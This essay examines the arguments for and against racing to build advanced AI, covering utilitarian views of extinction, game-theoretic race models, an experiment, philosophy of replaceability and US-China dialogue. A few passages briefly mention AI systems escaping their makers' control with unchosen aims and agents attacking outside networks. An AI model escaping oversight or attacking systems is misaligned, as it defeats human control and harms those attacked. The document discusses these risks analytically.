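Matthew Barnett thinks the usual case for delaying AI isn't really utilitarian. (He co-founded Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate work, so he has a stake in faster progress.) He argues that AI systems that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, could go on to build a civilisation of their own. A utilitarian counts the welfare of any being that has feelings, whatever it is made of. If the AI systems could be happy, much of the future that Bostrom wanted to protect in 2003 might survive without us. Barnett concludes that people who regard human extinction as the loss of nearly all future value are relying on a preference for the human species.

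He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But he thinks this is a concern about people alive now, who would also lose from slower medical progress. He thinks speeding up is the more sensible personal choice for someone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%.

One reply is that AI systems may have no feelings, in which case a universe full of them would contain no welfare. Barnett accepts that this would be a utilitarian reason for delay, but says supporters of delay seldom argue for it and many of them expect AI to be conscious. Another reply is that conscious AI systems might not care about anyone's happiness, including their own. Systems that escape their makers' control will have aims that nobody chose, and most possible aims have nothing to do with welfare. Barnett answers that we know too little about those aims to assume they would be worse than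 ours.

Barnett's argument works only if the two futures are very nearly equal in value. If an AI civilisation would on average be 99% as good as a human one, losing control would mean losing 1% of the value of a billion-year future. Lowering the chance of that by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 100,000 years. Barnett could say that the true figure might as easily be 101%. A utilitarian would then have no long-term reason to delay or to hurry, and the interests of living people would decide the question.

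Some people accept the charge and see no reason to apologise for wanting human civilisation to continue, though that preference isn't utilitarian. They are entitled to it, but they can no longer present their case for delay as a neutral calculation. Barnett's view is also a problem for the national version of the race argument, because someone who doesn't care whether humans or machines inherit the future has little reason to care whether the machines are American or Chinese.

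### Is losing as bad as extinction?

Scientists on the American atomic bomb project faced this comparison in 1942. Edward Teller had suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans, and Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led part of the project. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton wrote that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million.

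There are good reasons to doubt the number. Compton was recalling events from many years earlier, and the figure comes from Buck's article, not from any surviving calculation. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, not a matter of probability. The remark about slavery is better supported, because Compton published it himself, but he wrote it after the Allies had won. The project continued, so nobody had to act on his principle.

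The reported threshold is still useful for comparison. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10%, more than 30,000 times as high. If only people alive in 1942 counted, a threshold as low as Compton's would make sense only if a Nazi victory was hardly worse than an Allied one, which he can't have believed. It looks much less strange if he was thinking of all future generations, because even a thousand years of Nazi rule would be a tiny part of humanity's future, provided that it ended.

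The main disagreement about AI is whether defeat would ever end. If robots could protect a dictator from every revolt, as Aschenbrenner fears, defeat might be as permanent as extinction. It would still be better than extinction if most people's lives under the dictator were worth living, and worse if they weren't. Many people have lived under harsh dictatorships and thought their lives worth living, which is some evidence that defeat would be better.

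Philosophers argued about a similar choice during the Cold War. In *Missiles and Morals* (1982), Douglas Lackey argued on utilitarian grounds that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. He accepted that this would make Soviet aggression more likely. But an all-out nuclear war requires two nuclear powers, and he thought that avoiding even a small chance of one mattered more than what America might lose.

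Gregory Kavka and Russell Hardin replied in the same journal in 1983. They also weighed consequences, but were less confident than Lackey about what those would be. Kavka doubted that a disarmed America would be as safe from Soviet attack or blackmail as Lackey supposed. Hardin stressed that a good case for disarming together may not support disarming alone.

The case for disarming depends heavily on the point that Kavka questioned, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that keeping the weapons brings a 2% chance of a war that kills 500 million people, or ten million deaths on average, and that a Soviet strike on a disarmed America would kill 50 million. Disarming then reduces the average number of deaths if the chance of that strike is below 20%, and increases it if the chance is higher. Lackey and Kavka could agree on the value of every life and still disagree about disarmament,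 because no one could measure that chance.

Lackey's argument is weaker when applied to AI. The United States could have ruled out an all-out nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union by disarming, but giving up superintelligence wouldn't rule out a loss of control, because one careless developer anywhere is enough to cause one. A utilitarian who would rather lose to China than risk extinction must therefore also ask how likely China is to cause extinction after winning.

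## Allow for a rival who reasons the same way

An American official may say that the country must skip a safety measure because China will race ahead without one, and a Chinese official can say the same about America. If both countries act on this reasoning, both drop the measure and neither gains a lead. The basic sum leaves this out because it treats the rival's carelessness as a fixed number. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lets the rival's choice vary too.

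### Three games from one formula

Suppose two equally matched sides each decide whether to keep a safety measure. As before, a safe win is worth 100 to the winner and 40 to the loser, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. Each side has a 50% chance of finishing first if both make the same choice, but a side that skips the measure while the other keeps it has a 60% chance. A winner who kept the measure has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe. The table shows our side's expected value at three levels of risk for a winner who skipped it. The rival's expected values are the same with the roles reversed.

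| Choices | Skipping carries a 12% risk | Skipping carries a 16% risk | Skipping carries a 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the measure | 66.5 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| We skip, the rival keeps | 68.0 | 65.6 | 57.2 |
| We keep, the rival skips | 59.1 | 58.2 | 54.8 |
| Both skip | 61.6 | 58.8 | 49.0 |

At 12%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by skipping the measure, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and get 61.6 each, although each would have got 66.5 if both had kept it.

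At 16%, the race is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each side now prefers to keep the measure if the other does, but would rather skip it than be the only one keeping it, so the outcome depends on how much they trust each other. With these numbers, we should keep the measure if we think the rival is at least 42% likely to do the same.

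At 30%, a careless winner is so likely to ruin its own victory that we should keep the measure even if the rival skips it. We are worse off when the rival skips it, and skipping it ourselves would only add to the danger.

In this example, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 14.5% and a stag hunt at 17.4%. So anyone who says we have to race because China will is making a claim about how dangerous racing is, usually without giving a number. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the prisoner's dilemma a central part of the case for racing to AGI, but they reject it, partly because they think racing makes the other side more likely to race.

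Each side acts on its own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Suppose we put the risk at 30% and the rival puts it at 12%. The rival will skip the measure, and by our estimate we get 54.8 points instead of 66.5. Evidence that changed the rival's mind would gain us nearly 12 points, about twice what we gain by keeping the measure ourselves. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer suggests that Beijing's opposition to a slowdown may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

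### Why AI may not be an arms race

Katja Grace, writing in Time, described a classic arms race as one in which two countries spend heavily on weapons and neither gains an advantage, but a country that stops spending loses. In theory, either country could still get ahead and win. Grace argued that AI is different because "the winner may be advanced AI itself," so rushing can be the losing move. The table's last column shows this situation.

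Whether we are in that situation depends on facts that the phrase "arms race" leaves out. Those Grace listed include how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one side's safety work protects everyone, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond. She didn't claim to know all the answers, but she argued that nobody should assume the ones that favour racing.

Grace also noted that a race can look different to the people in it than to everyone else. It may hardly matter to the public whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it matters a great deal to their investors. If a safe win by either company is worth 100 to the public, skipping the measure is the wrong choice for the public in every column of the table. Two companies can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma even when the public has no reason to care which of them wins, and a rule that binds both would help the public.

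### How teams trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, and its AI then succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The smaller µ is, the more the race depends on who takes fewer precautions rather than on who is more capable.

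"Enmity," e, is how much a team minds losing to another team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The values of 100 and 40 in the table above amount to an enmity of 0.6. A team that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success has an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out of the model.

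Suppose two teams, with µ and e both equal to 1, don't know their own capability or each other's. Both have chosen the same safety level, s, and one considers cutting its own by a tiny amount, ε.

1. The cut raises that team's chance of winning by ε. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, which here is just s, so the team gains sε.
2. The team would have won half the time anyway. In those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which costs ε ÷ 2 on average.
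3. The gain equals the cost when s is one half. Neither team can then do better by changing its own choice alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

The chance of disaster is therefore 50%. When both teams can see each other's capability, the stronger team will win, but only if it keeps its safety low enough that the weaker team has no reason to undercut it. The highest safety level that meets this condition is the capability gap divided by e. The average gap is one third, so average safety falls to one third and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

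The model's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with µ at 1:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because teams that know they are level will keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other until hardly any is left. Teams that don't know where they stand have less reason to cut safety, because they have to choose one level of it for every case, and much of what they gave up would gain them nothing.

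The 50% in the table would fall to zero if µ were 2 instead of 1, so these percentages aren't forecasts. But the result about knowledge should worry anyone who publishes estimates of how close the race is or gives speeches about a rival catching up. It also complicates arms control, because inspectors who check how careful a rival is will probably also learn how advanced it is. The model can't show whether inspections would be worthwhile despite this, because its teams can't make promises or check them.

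### What later models changed

*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as many rounds and assumes that the careless player bears the risk. That second assumption fits a company whose faulty product would ruin only the company, but not a loss of control that harms everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) starts from the 2013 model and considers a promise by the winner to share its profits, which would reduce enmity by making losing less painful.

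Other models suggest that secrecy has dangers of its own. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. They race forever if the risk is low and never race if it is high, much as in the table of three games. When the firms hide their capabilities, they find it harder to sustain a slower pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises that work and adds a model of three companies moving from AI that can automate its own engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. If they race, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the pace for all three, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4%.

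The companies in Gan's model race because each wants the prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the harm that its speed might cause. If they all published their discoveries immediately, both reasons would disappear and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real companies, however, publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. If only one company in the model slows down, the others slow only partway, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit.

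Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. The accord's audits could reduce risk by increasing safety work, but each company would still gain just as much from speeding up. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race as fast as the scenario assumes. The model is therefore not independent evidence that AI is this dangerous. It is useful for showing how much more a common rule can achieve than one company's promise, if the danger is close to that large.

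### An experiment with a small prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 participants online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more for that round. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

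Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time, with 64% in the 10% group and 56% in each of the others. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect fewer than seven points each, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. For players who stick to one option throughout, the 60% and 90% games are stag hunts, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice, so people may have chosen Unsafe because they expected their opponents to. Some may also have misjudged the odds, although everyone had passed a comprehension test.

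Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They looked for other patterns and found that the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled when an opponent had just chosen it. In the analysis they planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the effect was much smaller and just missed statistical significance.

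The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han report how position changed the odds of choosing Unsafe, but don't give separate rates for players ahead and behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step ahead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Being ahead didn't make players more careful if they had just chosen Unsafe.

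We can't infer directly from this game how companies or states would behave. The players couldn't talk or make agreements, and a setback hurt only the winner. Every group faced a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself makes people careless. But many players took risks even where mutual caution would have paid far better. That is some reason to doubt that companies and governments will restrain themselves just because it is in their interest.

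### If everyone followed the same advice

Derek Parfit described a general form of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory collectively self-defeating if people who all succeed in following it do worse, by the theory's own standard, than if none of them had. In his example, each of two parents can either save their own child from a small harm or save the other's child from a larger one. If both save their own child, both children suffer the larger harm.

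Two governments that each put their own citizens first can be in the same position. In the 12% column, each does what is best for its own people given the other's choice, and both peoples end up with 61.6 instead of 66.5. Parfit thought a morality with this result needed revising, because people should be able to follow a morality together. He thought parents in such cases should do what is best for all the children, provided that enough other parents will do the same.

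A theory that gives everyone the same aim avoids this problem. At 12%, the two sides' values add up to 133.0 when both keep the measure, 127.1 when one does and 123.2 when neither does. Someone who cared equally about both sides would therefore keep the measure whatever the rival did. The dilemma comes from each side's preference for its own victory. It can return if both sides care about everyone but disagree about what is good for people, as an American democrat and a Chinese communist might.

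Immanuel Kant's test, from 1785, is to act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. Suppose the principle is "drop a safety measure whenever keeping it would let a rival win." If everyone followed it, nobody would gain the lead they dropped the measure to get. A defender of racing might choose a narrower principle, such as "drop the measure only to prevent a permanent dictatorship." That may pass the test, but the defender would have to accept it when Chinese officials applied it to their own fears of American domination. The defender would also have to show that keeping the measure would likely lead to a permanent dictatorship.

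Rule utilitarians reach a similar conclusion by weighing consequences. They judge an act by whether it follows the rule that would have the best results if generally accepted. The economist John Harsanyi explained in 1977 that an ordinary utilitarian treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed and picks the best single act, whereas a rule utilitarian picks one policy for everyone who reasons the same way. J. J. C. Smart had objected in 1956 that it is irrational to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. Even if Smart is right, governments have a practical reason to choose policies rather than single acts, because rivals watch what they do and respond. A government that drops a safety measure this year affects what its rival expects next year.

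### When the rival won't keep the rule

Realists answer that a rule binds us only if the rival keeps it. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "covenants, without the sword, are but words," and no government above America and China can enforce a treaty between them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the side that keeps the safety measure alone gets 59.1, the worst result in that column. Harsanyi's reasoning doesn't remove this problem, because it applies only among people who follow the same policy. Parfit also concedes the point in his proviso about enough other parents.

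Realists are right that an official shouldn't assume a rival's good faith. But distrust justifies racing only when the danger is low enough that skipping the safety measure is our best response. In the 30% column, a realist who expects China to cheat should still keep the measure. Where the danger is lower, distrust is a reason to seek mutual restraint we can check and enforce, since both sides would still be better off if both held back.

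### What would make restraint safe

Verification helps by shortening the time in which a side can benefit from cheating. Suppose the values in the 12% column build up evenly over the race. Compared with mutual restraint, cheating then gains 1.5 points while it stays hidden and loses 4.9 once the other side finds out and stops restraining itself. The cheating would have to stay hidden for more than three-quarters of the race to produce a net gain. This protection fails if AI suddenly starts improving much faster, because a few weeks of hidden cheating might then decide the outcome.

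Checking compliance with an AI agreement is harder than counting missiles. Leicht and Singer say that the companies would first have to agree what to measure, such as what their models can do or how much computing power goes into developing new ones. Evaluators inside the companies could then check compliance. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier developers have signed a statement calling for tools that would make it possible to slow AI development deliberately, but Singer warns that the science of verification is at an early stage. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which would defeat any agreement that relies on monitoring large data centres.

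Deterrence means ensuring that a rival would be worse off if it cheated. The mildest threat is to drop our own restraint if the rival drops its restraint, which is believable because we would want to do so anyway. A government could also offer to loosen chip restrictions while an agreement holds and tighten them if it fails. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang went further in 2025, proposing that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough, and bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

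Staged agreements start with steps that are useful even if the other side cheats. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It didn't need to trust Moscow to want Soviet weapons under control. Rendall and colleagues argue that sharing ways to control AI makes sense for the same reason. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but says the two countries can still cooperate to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents. This wouldn't require America to trust China, share its best models or slow down. If small steps work, each side learns something about the other before it risks more. But steps chosen because they don't slow anyone down leave the incentive to race in place.

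### How a lead could start a war

In the 2013 model, a large gap between the teams is good for safety, because the leader can be careful without much risk of losing. But the weaker team in that model can't attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A country might fear that a rival's AI would soon find its nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that its own missiles couldn't get through. Even a mistaken fear could make that country quicker to strike in a crisis.

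The danger is greater because neither side can reliably measure the other's AI, so both might expect to win. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a race for AI could make the existing dispute over the island more likely to end in war. A deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI programme seems unlikely at present. Rendall and colleagues note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that both leading countries have nuclear weapons. They think this could change if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

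The calculation should include this possibility. In the original example, skipping the safety measure came out ahead by only 0.7. If the faster pace also added one percentage point to the chance of a war as bad as a catastrophe, keeping the measure would come out ahead. People who want a large lead for the sake of safety should therefore explain how they would reassure the country that is behind. As Rendall and colleagues read it, Aschenbrenner's plan seems to assume that America could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it.

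### The US-China steps of September 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive. The two-day summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but the countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

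The two governments described these steps in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council on an "AI Dialogue." The two names mean much the same thing, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The countries also agreed to speed up work on communication between their militaries in a crisis (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

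None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, so it doesn't change the numbers in the table of three games. The channel could do more to prevent an accidental war. If an American company's agents escaped and began attacking Chinese networks, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that Washington hadn't ordered the attack. That requires someone to answer, and both sides need to know which incidents to report. As of 17 November the talks were still to come, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

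## Test the claim that someone worse will build it anyway

A company under pressure to slow down can reply that slowing down would only hand the work to a less careful rival. This reply relies on replaceability, the claim that an act makes little difference because someone else would do it anyway. Replaceability is central to the corporate version of the race argument, and researchers also use it to explain why they work at companies they think are dangerous.

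Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that the "only viable justifications" for building superintelligence now depend on the possibility that someone else will build it instead. He considers its medical and economic benefits serious, but doesn't think they justify the present risk.

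### What replaceability requires

The argument works only if someone else would build the same AI soon. If Anthropic stopped today, another American company might reach the same point within weeks. If every American company stopped, Chinese developers would probably need several months to catch up, and researchers could use that time to make AI safer.

The replacement also has to be worse. A company that leaves the field to an equally careful rival loses its profits but doesn't make the world more dangerous.

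And the careful developer must not make everyone else hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless developers are certain to build superintelligence and that their risk of catastrophe is 20%. A careful developer joins the race, with a 30% chance of finishing first and a risk of only 10% if it does. The total risk falls to

0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 20% = 17%

But the others now have one more competitor and may respond by taking fewer precautions. If their risk rises to 25%, the total becomes 20.5%, so the careful developer has made things worse by joining. Joining lowers the total risk only if the others' risk stays below about 24%.

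The industry's history gives some reason to worry that careful newcomers join the race without displacing anyone worse. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first, and co-founded OpenAI. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees who wanted more caution left to found Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year, and Google hurried out its own chatbot. Neither new company replaced a careless one, so the race gained two fast competitors. Their founding may still have been good on balance, since nobody knows what Google would have done without them.

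Carlsmith grants that Anthropic's researchers have helped speed up AI. He still thinks the company probably does more good than harm, because a leading developer can do things that outsiders can't. It can study the most capable models, show the public evidence of danger, and set an example that rivals may follow, which Anthropic hopes will lead to a "race to the top." He thinks today's world would be worse without Anthropic. But he warns that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would have done instead, and that the company may have drawn too many safety researchers into one place.

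### George and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers were arguing about replaceability long before AI companies used the argument. The most famous example is Bernard Williams's, from *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job is putting a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it with more zeal.

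A utilitarian will tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

He traces it to what he calls negative responsibility. A consequentialist cares about what happens, not about who does it, so George is as responsible for what the keener chemist does after his refusal as for what he does himself. Williams thinks each of us is specially responsible for our own acts. George may have built his life partly around opposing these weapons. A utilitarian expects him to put that commitment aside because a stranger's enthusiasm makes the results of refusing worse, and Williams calls this "an attack on his integrity." Integrity here means acting on the convictions that are most deeply one's own.

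Williams thinks integrity can sometimes be outweighed. In his other example, a traveller named Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, though he denies that this is obvious.

An AI developer's position is more like George's than Jim's. Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, and the villagers are begging him to accept, whereas a developer is guessing what its rivals will do, and most of the people it puts at risk don't know it is making this choice. Williams also remarks that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative," the captain would be lying. The same is true of a company that says its competitors force it to drop a safety measure. Competitors may put the company at a disadvantage if it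 keeps the measure, but the company still decides whether to keep it.

### Clean hands at other people's expense

The utilitarian reply is that George would be avoiding guilt while other people suffered the consequences. If the keener chemist finishes a weapon two years sooner, George's refusal to take part won't help its victims. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) makes this objection with a story from Dostoevsky. An old woman in a lake of fire once gave an onion to a beggar, the only good deed of her life. An angel holds out the onion to pull her to heaven, and other sinners grab hold of her. She kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks.

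Glover would not despise a man in Jim's place who couldn't bring himself to shoot. He would see a good trait that was too strong. He has less patience with a man who refuses because he has read Williams and wants to preserve his integrity, even though shooting would save nineteen lives.

Williams answered in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He agreed that some people who refuse are self-indulgent. Such a person cares about "not so much other people, as himself caring about other people." But someone who refuses to make a weapon may hate what it does to its victims without thinking about his own virtue. Williams added that a utilitarian can be self-indulgent too, if he is attached to an image of himself as benevolent. A researcher who stays at an AI company because he likes to think of himself as the careful one is open to the same charge as one who resigns to feel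 innocent.

This exchange doesn't refute the utilitarian's main point that pure motives don't help the victims if refusing makes things worse. Williams replies that an act can be wrong even if it doesn't make things worse.

### The bandits and the beans

Glover is a consequentialist, but he doesn't accept "someone else will do it" without checking. If that excuse were always good, he says, it would also clear a hired killer or a guard at a Nazi gas chamber, since someone else could always be found to take the job.

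He begins with a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one person's meal, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed no one, but the villagers are just as hungry as before.

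Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, we should count each person's share of it, even if that share is too small to notice. He calls this the principle of divisibility. If a hundred acts like mine together do a noticeable harm, I have done a hundredth of it. The principle doesn't apply to cases with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where one more vote for a candidate who is already winning changes nothing.

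Much of the risk from racing is a matter of degree, because each researcher who speeds up development leaves a little less time for safety work. Suppose a thousand researchers together raise the chance that everyone dies by one percentage point, though none of them notices having any effect. With about eight billion people alive, that is an expected 80 million deaths, or 80,000 per researcher.

But divisibility doesn't answer George's older colleague. If another bandit is waiting to take my beans, the villagers will go hungry whether or not I join the raid. In such cases, Glover considers the side effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses it can look for more useful research, which the replacement might never have considered. Refusing on principle may also lower colleagues' opinion of weapons work. A scientist who takes the job planning to work slowly will have to deceive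 people every day, and the habit may spread beyond the laboratory.

Refusals can also lead to other refusals. Glover calls this a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, where each person who sells makes the next more likely to sell. A single resignation from an AI company might do nothing, or it might persuade ten others to leave, and nobody can tell in advance which will happen.

Side effects don't always favour refusing. Glover admits that someone with a large family, no influence and no prospect of other work might do better to take the job. George's situation is close to this.

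### Parfit's moral arithmetic

In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes mistakes people make when they add up the effects of what they do together. He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can lift them all out, and four others are ready to do it. I could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by myself. If I join, I might claim a fifth of the credit, or twenty lives, and think this better than saving ten. But the miners will live either way, so my joining saves no one extra and leaves the ten to die. Parfit concludes that I should ask what would happen if I acted differently, and ignore my share.

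This supports the replaceability argument, but that argument applies to good work as well as bad. A safety researcher who joins a company can't take credit for work that the next applicant would have done equally well. Someone who argues that a worse developer would build the system anyway should also ask whether anyone else would make it safer in their place.

Parfit's next case shows a problem with this method. X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made any difference, yet both plainly acted wrongly. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. On this view, if two companies each release a dangerous system, neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other's release.

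He later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, that the mistake had been his and that "we never need to appeal to these effects." Kagan (2011) discusses related cases, in which many people together do harm although no single act seems to make a difference. He grants that such cases might reasonably be thought a problem for consequentialism, but argues that a consequentialist can answer it by looking at the expected results of each act.

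In practice, no company knows for certain that a rival would take its place if it stopped. Suppose a company has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and is 95% sure that a rival would replace it. If the rival's risk is also 10%, stopping lowers the total risk from 10% to 9.5%. If the rival's risk is 11%, stopping raises the total to about 10.5%. The decision therefore depends on whether the company is slightly more careful than its rival, which it is badly placed to judge.

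### One researcher who joined and one who left

Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite putting the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause this or play an important part in it. He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge.

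He joined to help design the character and values of Claude, Anthropic's model. He argues that this could do good even if Anthropic as a whole does harm, although he accepts that employees usually strengthen whatever their employer is doing. He treats whether a moral line forbids the work as a separate question from its consequences. He mostly doesn't argue for an answer to that question, but he reports a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies are right to be there.

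He considers the argument that Anthropic should stop because it would want every developer to stop. He replies that some developers say they will go ahead whatever others do, so Anthropic can't get them to stop by setting an example. But he thinks a time may come when the company should drop out of the race alone, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

One reader said Carlsmith's post fully justified not working at Anthropic, and accused him of using contorted reasoning to defend a job he knew was unconscionable. The reader wanted him to work toward an international treaty instead. Another reader replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the objections differently.

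George's case helps show what they disagree about. George opposes everything his laboratory is for. Carlsmith thinks humanity will eventually need advanced AI or something as capable, but objects to building it before anyone knows how to do so safely. Carlsmith's job is also meant to make the system safer. The integrity objection is therefore weaker against him than against someone who thinks the work is wrong and does it anyway.

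Jacob Coxon was closer to George's position. He worked on pretraining, which gives a model most of its abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and said he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." By Stanciuc's account, he said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. He also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

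Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His account is therefore not evidence that Anthropic has broken rules, and he still held shares in OpenAI. But he criticised both companies and gave up money to do so.

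Hubinger shares Coxon's fears but stayed. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, but wrote that it doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. He and Coxon seem to disagree less about the risk than about how to respond to it.

Anthropic can presumably hire another pretraining researcher, so Coxon's departure may not have slowed its work. But his post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and it drew Hubinger's admission. Glover's point about side effects applies, although few people who resign can expect that much attention. Four days later Amodei called for a slowdown, but the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon had anything to do with it.

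### Why each developer thinks it is the careful one

Most people rate themselves too highly on this sort of question. In 1981, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked a group of American students how safely they drove compared with the others in the room, and 88% put themselves in the safer half.

AI companies think they are more careful than their rivals. OpenAI's founders trusted themselves more than they trusted Google, and Anthropic's founders trusted themselves more than they trusted OpenAI. In 2023, while starting xAI, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk argued that an AI built to seek the truth would be the safest kind. At most one of these companies can be the most careful, so the others are using a false belief to justify racing.

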